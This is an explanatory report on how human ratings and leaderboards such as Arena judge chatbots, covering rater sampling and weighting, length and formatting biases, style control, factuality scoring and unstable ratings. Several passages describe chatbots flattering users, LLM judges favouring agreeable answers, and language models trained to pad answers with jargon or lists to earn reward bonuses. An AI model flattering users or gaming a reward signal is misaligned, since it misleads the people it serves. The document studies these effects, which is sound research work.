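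Zhang and colleagues also built the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. They hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the researchers avoid calling it representative because it was matched on fewer traits than the YouGov samples were.

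When the researchers drew sets of four ordinary answers from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a security-minded one. Asking the model for diverse values, as they did for Community Alignment, raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, so different groups can seem to have the same preferences because the answers didn't differ enough.

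### Raters who looked the same

That cannot explain the results of Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, because their raters always chose between an action that displayed a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness) and one that went against it. Ten people from a pool of 550 judged which action was better in each of 2,262 short dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit the fear to the team or hide it.

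The share of ratings that favoured the trait, which the researchers call the support rate, hardly varied with age:

| Trait | 18–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 51% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 48% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 47% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 42% | 42% | 41% |

Ratings from men and women were within two points of each other on every trait, and ratings from England and the US were within four. The largest gap by age was six points, on empathy. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if every rating came from a different person, but each rater supplied about 42 ratings, so a few unusual people could be responsible. Even if the gap is real, the youngest group gave only about 15% of the empathy ratings, and doubling that share would raise the overall figure by less than one point.

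This stability is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the support rates are averages over hundreds of dilemmas. If 80% of the young and 20% of the old favour the empathetic action in one dilemma, and the proportions are reversed in another, both groups have a support rate of 50% despite disagreeing sharply on both dilemmas. Taubenfeld and colleagues also told the AI model that wrote the dilemmas to make the trait the better choice in some, the worse choice in others and a toss-up in the rest, so any group that usually sees which action is sensible will have a support rate near the middle.

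About 93% of the ratings came from the US and England, so the study provides little evidence about differences between cultures.

### Which tasks bring out group differences

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 2.8 places could reflect a difference of about three percentage points in win rate, because ranks magnify small differences between closely matched models. Gaps of that size also appear in the dilemma study, where averaging over many dilemmas can hide large differences.

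The tasks differed as well. In the dilemma study, everyone saw the same problem and chose between two courses of action, each described in a few words. HUMAINE's participants picked their own subject and judged a whole conversation, including its tone, level of detail and reply speed, so age could affect their ratings in more ways. Older participants had particular trouble telling models apart on task performance, where ties rose from 32% among the youngest to 39% among those aged 55 and over. On communication style, all age groups called ties about equally often, which does not fit an explanation in which age affects only judgments of style.

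Values are another likely source of differences. In PRISM's opening survey, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, and most people gave similar ratings. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread across the scale. Groups have more room to differ on questions about values because individuals disagree more, but the YouGov survey shows that groups don't always differ on such questions.

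These comparisons suggest that demographic mix matters most when raters ask their own questions and judge the whole experience, or when their groups are known to disagree about the subject. It probably matters least for fixed, everyday questions. But the studies differ in their raters, models and statistics as well as their tasks, so this is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving the same people both kinds of task and comparing the age gaps, separately for each dilemma where the questions are fixed.

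### Cells with too few people

Post-stratification works best with a few large groups, but each added trait multiplies the number of cells (combinations such as "Black, 18 to 34, Conservative"). HUMAINE had only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, fewer than one for every ten pairs of models. Even for a single two-way choice, the margin of error with 26 ratings is about 19 percentage points either way. When Petrova and colleagues split the data by all three of age, ethnicity and politics, 47% of the cells had fewer than 100 observations.

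Weighting amplifies chance variation in groups with few raters. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the target population but supplies only five of 1,000 raters. Each of the five gets a weight of 10, so if one of them switches their vote, the overall result moves by one percentage point, compared with a tenth of a point without weighting.

Analysts can leave small groups out. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which studies how different demographic groups rate texts for qualities such as politeness, removes groups with too few ratings for stable estimates. This avoids reporting noise as a group's opinion, but the people removed are often those whom representative sampling was meant to include. Partial pooling keeps them in and pulls their estimates towards everyone else's. If a small group really does have unusual tastes, pooling understates the difference that the weights are supposed to correct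 for.

HUMAINE's formula avoids the smallest cells by adding up separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it has no term for a preference found only among, say, older Black Conservatives. Petrova and colleagues used tie rates to check the assumption that these effects simply add up. They found that combinations of traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation between cells, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The effects were small in the US, where no combination moved the tie rate by more than two points from what the separate effects predicted. In the UK the largest deviation was 8.5 points, but some of the cells there were tiny. The check covers only how often people called a tie, so it does not show whether combinations of traits change which model they prefer.

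### People the weights cannot reach

Weights can correct only for traits the organiser recorded. HUMAINE did not stratify by gender, education or socioeconomic status. If graduates are over-represented in every age band and prefer different answers from other raters, their preferences will still skew the ranking after the analyst weights by age.

An organiser can ask raters about education and add it to the weights, since official statistics show how many people have degrees. Experience with chatbots is harder to weight for because the census doesn't record it. In late 2023, 28% of PRISM's participants said they were very familiar with language models and 10% said they were not familiar at all, but an analyst would need another survey to find the population's proportions and set the weights.

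Panel membership is an even harder problem, because neither quotas nor weights can make panel members typical of their group. The sample includes only members, and post-stratification assumes that non-members in the same cell would give the same ratings on average.

In the example of groups X and Y, let X be younger people and Y older people. Older people as a whole still prefer answer A 30% of the time, but suppose that the older people on the panel are keen on technology and prefer it 60% of the time. The pool then gives A

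0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%

and post-stratification lowers this to

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 60% = 64%

The true figure is still 46%. Weighting corrects the age mix exactly but removes only 4 of the 22 points of error, so the result still favors the wrong answer. If the older panel members liked A 90% of the time, weighting would increase the error from 28 points to 36, because it would give more influence to the least typical people in the pool.

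The panel's own data would not reveal whether its members judge answers differently from other people of the same age and ethnicity. To find out, researchers could draw people at random from the whole population, for instance by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and have them judge the same pairs of answers as matching panel members. They would need to persuade most of those people to take part, including some who have never used a chatbot.

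## What raters reward besides quality

Matching a rater pool to its target population corrects an unrepresentative mix of raters, but it can't remove a bias that people of all kinds share. If users of every age and country take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, a perfectly representative pool will still reward confident mistakes.

Existing votes show which features winning answers tend to have, but not whether those features caused the win, because a better model may also write longer answers or use more lists. To find the cause, researchers have to change one feature and keep the rest of the answer the same.

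### Errors behind a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and some with one to sound cautious. Crowdworkers from Prolific marked which answers contained factual errors, and their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups marked these shares of answers as factually wrong:

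| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones.

The 300 answers covered five kinds of instruction, so each figure comes from only about 50 or 60 answers. Chance could explain why the researchers found more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Hosking and colleagues concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

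Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a companion experiment, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different question, and raters scored it lower than the other answer over 97% of the time. They were paying attention, but checking a claim takes much more work than noticing that an answer is off topic. Raters also showed a halo effect, marking the swapped answers as factually wrong more often even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

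These raters may want accurate answers but miss the errors. Unlike Ben in the rice example, they don't necessarily like the feature they reward. More time or expertise could help them catch errors but would not change a taste for long answers.

Asking raters to score accuracy separately may not be enough. Wu and Aji (2025) found in *Style Over Substance* that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made language models better judges, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

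### Length and formatting in people's choices

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares winning and losing answers in 49,865 human votes from Arena and in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 chooses between a model's answer and one GPT-4 wrote.

| Feature of the answer | Human votes: winners / losers | GPT-4's choices: winners / losers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 |
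| Contains bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.73% / 0.62% | 1.99% / 1.40% |
| Contains a link | 1.20% / 1.08% | 1.58% / 1.32% |

Answers that won human votes were 20% longer than those that lost and used more lists and bold text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also favors emojis and links but humans do not. The human votes show a similar tendency, but only about 360 winning answers and 310 losing ones contained an emoji, too few to tell whether humans share the preference.

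*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested the causal effect of five features on raters' preferences: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to have more of it, then rewrote the results to have less. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

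People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of cases and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. The reward models in the study chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

The experiment's result for length is the opposite of the pattern on Arena, most likely because longer answers on Arena often contain more information, while the experiment added mostly padding. If so, Ben, who would have chosen five paragraphs of repetition, is less typical than he would seem from the Arena votes.

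The raters also worked under different conditions. They had passed Prolific's test for AI tasks and had to justify each choice in writing, which discourages skimming. The padding could also be clumsy. In one example from the paper, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training", which a reader might reject for its style rather than its length.

### What preference models exaggerate

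A preference model is a reward model or chatbot used to judge which answer is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to four reward models, which chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time. Three of the researchers made the human judgments on vagueness, because the questions required expertise in language technology.

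Across all five features, the preference models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. When the three human raters reached a majority, an individual rater also dissented from it about 22% of the time, averaged over the five features. A fourth person would probably dissent more often, since each of the three had helped to form the majority. The models therefore disagree with people more than people disagree with each other, but by well under 39 points.

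The researchers looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, whose labels they treat as human choices. An answer with a list was chosen over one without a list 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon was chosen over one without jargon 54.4% of the time.

A reward model can turn a slight preference like this into a consistent one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. If a reward model learns exactly this bonus for jargon, it will score the answer with jargon higher every time two answers are otherwise equal, although people would choose that answer only about 54 times in 100. So a reward model that picks jargon at a high rate doesn't necessarily overestimate how much people like it. But a language model trained to maximise the reward will add jargon wherever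 it earns the bonus.

Preference models can also learn a bias from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on data from which they had removed answers with lists, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. After they added pairs in which the list version always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, it preferred lists 77.5% of the time. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer with bold text to the same answer without it 89.5% of the time. No humans judged those pairs, so the result doesn't show how far the model's preference differs from people's.

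### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, which suggests they had no overall preference. The reward models chose it at a similar rate, but three chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

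This doesn't mean that people are indifferent to flattery, because the researchers generated the questions and the raters were watching a model agree with someone else. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up has often just seen their own opinion praised, which was the situation behind the GPT-4o rollback. The researchers also told GPT-4o not to overdo it in its rewrites, and each conversation had only one exchange. In a test closer to ordinary use, researchers would ask participants for their own opinions and randomly assign them an agreeable or a neutral answer.

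Arena voters write their own prompts. In a 2025 analysis, Arena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of 100 Elo points. But an enthusiastic answer doesn't necessarily agree with the user, and the models that write enthusiastically may be better in other ways.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this comes from users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Rewarding a harsh tone on those prompts is not a bias, because the user asked for it.

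### How style control works

In August 2024 the Arena team introduced a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. LMSYS is the research group that started the leaderboard. The correction adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for length in tokens (words or parts of words) and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A - s_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4)

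Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has, relative to the total:

z = (f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference between 40 and 20 tokens large (0.33) and the difference between 520 and 500 small (0.02). The team then normalises each z so that the γ coefficients are comparable, and estimates them together with the models' scores. Each score then describes how a model would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting.

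The regression can estimate raters' preference for longer answers separately from the models' scores because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt while its score stays the same. If model A beats model B more often in battles where A's answer is relatively long, the regression attributes the difference in win rate to length.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 43 Elo points, enough to win 56% of votes between equal models. When the team left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

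Controlling for both length and formatting left a version of GPT-4o in first place, but Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when length alone was controlled for, but to 8th when formatting alone was, so its main handicap had been plain formatting.

The correction covers only the features someone thought to include. Arena's 2025 analysis also corrected for emojis and tone, which lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Scale AI controls for loading time as well as length and formatting on its Showdown leaderboard. None of these controls would catch a confident false statement that matches a true one in length, formatting and tone.

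### When the adjustment removes real value

Style control can remove real quality along with bias, because longer answers often contain more useful content. Suppose a model writes a longer answer when it works through a problem step by step, and users vote for it because the steps are useful. The regression attributes those votes to length. If the preference for length itself contributed 0.10 and the extra content contributed 0.149, the fitted coefficient would still be 0.249. A model whose answers were one standard deviation longer would lose 43 points, of which only 17 were due to bias. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, with step-by-step reasoning as its example, and proposes randomised trials to measure the effect of length.

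A bias towards the answer on the left is much easier to correct than a bias towards longer answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the team found a left-side bias in battles that start from an ordinary one-model chat, and added a term for it. If the site assigns sides at random, the left-hand answer is no better on average, so the term can only measure bias. A term for length may also measure quality, because models choose how long to write, often for good reason.

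Even if we knew exactly how much formatting affects ratings, we would still have to decide whether to remove that effect. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow. In the Flattery, Fluff, and Fog experiment, people strongly preferred structured answers even though the content was meant to stay the same, which suggests that they find structure useful. Arena now writes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job.

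The uncontrolled score suits someone choosing a chatbot for the public, because it measures which answers people prefer with their formatting intact. A developer who will strip out the formatting and pass the text to another program is better served by the style-controlled score. Neither score suits every prompt, because style control applies the same coefficient to a list in a recipe as to a list in a condolence letter. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard, after noticing that style had different effects there.

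### Checking votes against the facts

Surge AI, which sells expert ratings and so competes with Arena, argues in an undated article that such corrections can't make the votes reliable. It says it analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

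The examples fit what Hosking and colleagues found, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret. Someone who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would disagree with the voters about half the time. Taken literally, Surge's figure means the votes carry no information about quality as Surge judges it. Surge would also get a high figure if it had picked votes that looked wrong, or if its judges often called a tie where the voter had chosen a winner. Surge doesn't say how it selected the votes, who judged them or whether the judges knew which answer had won. It also gives no evidence for its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

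On 14 July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that measures factual errors directly. According to Arena, the system samples battles, splits each answer into individual claims, and keeps those that someone could check on the web. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality. If p_A and p_B are the two averages, the result is

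y = σ((p_A - p_B)/T)

where y is 1 for a clear win by A, 0 for a clear win by B and 0.5 for a tie. Arena sets T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. It then looks for the scores that minimise

(1 - w) × (error in predicting votes) + w × (error in predicting factuality results)

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The weight w is 25%. Users have to switch the new ranking on, since the default still leaves factuality out.

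Arena has checked over 2 million claims, and 87% of those in ordinary text chats were true. Models from OpenAI and xAI mostly hold steady or rise as the weight on factuality increases, while those from Anthropic and Google hold steady or fall. Arena finds only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality scores and their scores from human votes. Voters may be missing errors, but the correlation could also be weak because most models make errors at similar rates, even if voters punished every error.

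The measure needs the human votes because a model can avoid factual errors by making no claims. When only one answer makes checkable claims, Arena calls a tie if those claims are mostly true and gives that answer a loss if they are mostly false. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checking "very pedantic" and says that most people would prefer a helpful answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is entirely true. Averaging also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong publication date lowers an answer's score as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

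## Ratings with no stable preference behind them

Some ratings don't reflect a stable preference. In the PRISM dataset, one participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Style control and similar corrections assume stable preferences, because a researcher can estimate and subtract a rater's liking for long answers only if it persists.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report this case and argue that researchers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of rating:

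| Kind | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Ask the same question again later |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask an equivalent question in other words |
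| Measurement artifact | A misread task, a slip or a misused scale | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Swap the order of the answers; include answers that plainly fail |
| Genuine preference | A view the rater really holds, even if it is not fully settled | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Check that the view survives the other tests and fits the rater's other answers |

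Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and address artifacts by fixing the task or screening the raters. Methods that represent disagreement between people make sense only for genuine preferences.

### Where the tests come from

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, people changed their answers so often that they seemed to be choosing at random. Converse proposed a model in which everyone either has a fixed opinion or guesses. He called these unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

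Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question and 400 toss a coin. About 200 of the guessers will give the same answer twice by chance, so 80% of the sample looks consistent although only 60% have an opinion. If g is the share of guessers, then

share giving the same answer twice = 1 - g/2

A third interview can test the model. If the model is right, everyone who switched answers between the first two interviews was guessing, so their third answers should be unrelated to their second. Converse found almost exactly this pattern on a question about the government's role in electric power and housing. Answers to other questions came close to it, except among a small group who seemed to have really changed their minds.

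*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examines the same interviews and rejects the view that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that a person's answers can vary over time even when the attitude is real. Suppose every rater chooses answer A over answer B three times in four. Two choices by the same rater will match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, and the formula above would then class three quarters of the raters as guessers. A third round would distinguish the two explanations, because raters who have already switched will pick A half the time if they are guessing and 75% of the time if they mildly prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable.

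The idea of constructed preferences draws on *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995), which reviewed experiments where equivalent ways of asking led to different answers. For example, people may choose A over B when they have to pick one, but give B the higher score when they rate each option. A leaderboard based on choices and a study based on scores could therefore rank the same AI answers differently, even if every rater was careful.

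### How often scores diverged

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated two similar prompts, or answers to them. They used data from PRISM and from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people scored how harmful each of 150 prompts was. A language model measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the prompts are identical. The researchers counted a person's two ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

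| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | Answers, from terrible to perfect | Prompts, from benign to maximally harmful |
| Minimum similarity of prompts | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

The two datasets' rates are not comparable because PluriHarms has no repeated prompts and needed a looser threshold. Its 673 pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The 15-point limit is also roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores. If those differences followed a bell curve, about a third would exceed the limit.

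Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. Under the rule in the paper's appendix, a rater was consistent if they scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher (the main text words the rule differently). About 106 of the pairs of scores meet this rule, so more than two fifths of the 240 "inconsistencies" count as correct judgments in the paper's more detailed analysis.

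The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On these, 47 of 281 pairs of scores (17%) were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request. But the wording may have changed the meaning. One reactor prompt was about ignoring alarms, while the other was about maximising power output, which sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal. People scored the second 15 points lower on average. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. On a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

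### Why PRISM has two rates

PRISM's overall rate of 20% and its median of 56% can both be right because the overall rate is calculated from all the pairs pooled together, while the median is taken across raters. Suppose one rater has 90 similar pairs and is inconsistent on nine, while two others each have five pairs and are inconsistent on three. The overall rate is 15 out of 100, or 15%, but the median rater's rate is 60%.

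Another reason is probably that the median appears to come from a far larger pool of PRISM pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues use this pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold.

They do not explain why the pool is so much larger, but PRISM's design suggests a reason. Kirk and colleagues report that participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs with the same prompt, so the 8,011 conversations could supply up to 48,066 pairs. If most of the larger pool consists of these pairs, many of its "inconsistencies" are people following instructions by scoring a good answer higher than a bad one.

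### The 44 exact repeats

The smaller set has some of the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. Ghafouri and colleagues then also required the same model, which left 44 exact repeats. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

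The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the repeats that diverged, not 57% of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they left out the repeats on which people were consistent. All 18 divergent repeats involving greetings, thanks and similar phrases were non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But the result largely follows from how they assigned the categories, since they used the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

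PRISM's interface could also explain these ratings. After the opening turn, participants scored two answers sampled from the same model, and short answers can come out identical, so some of the 44 repeats may have appeared together on one screen rather than at different times. Several of the published examples also pair a high score with exactly 50, the middle of the slider. If the slider started there, a participant who moved one slider and left the other alone would produce this pattern. The difference in scores would then be an artifact of the interface rather than a sign that the participant had no opinion.

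A person's scores can also change without changing which answer they prefer. Someone who gives answer A 90 one day and 70 the next, but gives answer B 30 both times, prefers A on both days. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because it records how strongly people prefer an answer, though they concede that it is more demanding and adds some noise to each person's scores.

### Removing inconsistent raters

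To find out whether inconsistency affects majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each PluriHarms rater. Without repeated prompts, they used a substitute. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance in random sets of the rater's scores of the same size)

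A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A high ratio can reflect careful judgment rather than instability, because Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at different levels of harm. Suppose one rater gives about 90 to every prompt about children and about 10 to every prompt about privacy. These scores barely vary within a theme, so the ratio is close to zero. Another rater scores mild prompts low and severe prompts high in both themes, and has a ratio near 1. The second rater might give exactly the same scores next week and is arguably doing the job better.

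The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. But a rater who treats everything on a serious subject as dangerous will tend to have a low ratio and a high average, whether or not they would give the same scores again. The abstract also describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. That figure is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

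The paper's best-known result is that this filtering flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports a smaller figure. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The only figure close to the published 18.6% is the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

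Removing any half of the raters would flip some verdicts. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where opinion is often split. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, the share in a randomly chosen half can easily be 10 points higher or lower. A fairer test would compare the filter with removing raters at random. Even then, the changed verdicts would not necessarily be better.

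Selecting raters by background would probably not remove the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from traits including ethnicity, gender, age, education, politics, religion and three psychological measures. No difference between groups, such as women and men, was larger than 0.05. The harm theme accounted for about half of the variation that these traits left unexplained, and the individual rater for about a ninth. But this analysis relies on the same ratio, so it doesn't show whether traits predict how often people change their answer to a repeated question.

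### Asking the same question twice

A developer can measure a rater's consistency directly by repeating some items. For routine annotation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't remember their answers. If five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Each person then has 100 repeats, enough to measure an agreement rate of 80% to within about 8 points. With only 20 repeats, the margin is about 18 points, which may be enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters.

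Repeating questions won't reveal a rater who is consistently wrong. Ben, who takes length as a sign of effort, will choose the padded answer about rice every time. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant comforting will also answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues call this second problem, in which people interpret the same question differently, measurement non-invariance. To find it, researchers can interview raters about what they think the criteria mean, or look for items on which groups that otherwise rate alike differ.

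### Raters under strain

A rater's state of mind could also change their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's mood, attention or ability to regulate emotions. Hours of reading about abuse or self-harm might cause one, and fatigue could count too if it affects attention. The shift becomes a source of bias when it changes which answers raters choose.

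Suppose raters make a fraction f of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The share of all judgments that favor that kind of answer then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%.

Training can enlarge the effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 53% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of the model producing the favoured answer rather than the other are multiplied by

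exp(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

Shared working conditions can also make raters less independent. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within each group is 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

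All these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the bias as a hypothesis and have not measured it in any rater. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers often see violent or abusive material. Direct evidence of strain in people who compare chatbot answers is limited.

They predict that strained raters will favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user unconditionally and delay giving advice. They propose auditing a model's output for this style, using 200 prompts split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. If the hypothesis is right, the style should be stronger on distressing prompts than on the others. But a developer could produce the same pattern on purpose by training a model to comfort distressed users.

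A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model. The pilot can check whether the measurements work, but not whether human strain caused the style, because GPT-4o rather than people judged the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training.

Researchers could find more direct evidence in rater logs, for instance by checking whether someone's choices drift as they see more distressing prompts. An experiment would provide stronger evidence still. People would judge the same pairs before and after reading a block of distressing material, while a randomly assigned control group read neutral material. Changes in both directions would suggest noise, but a shift in one direction only among those who read the distressing material would suggest that strain biases judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such studies would need ethical review because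 they could traumatise participants again.

### Raters who let an AI model answer

A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice may be very consistent, but the preference is the chatbot's. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a community survey on collecting data from people, describes widely available language models as a new challenge for studies that rely on free-text responses. Evidence about written responses doesn't show how often raters let a chatbot choose between two answers, and a click has no wording that might reveal the chatbot's involvement. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from using a language model to write their responses, but such a request depends on participants' honesty.

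Careless work is easier to document. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and language models work out whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers for inattention or poor work. It still had to pay them, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. The study doesn't measure AI use, and its task differs from comparing chatbot answers. But it shows why researchers need to screen crowdworkers, and a chatbot could help an inattentive worker pass the screening.

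Suppose people choose the more agreeable answer half the time, as they did in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and a fifth of raters secretly use a chatbot that chooses it 80% of the time. The agreeable answer's share rises to

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

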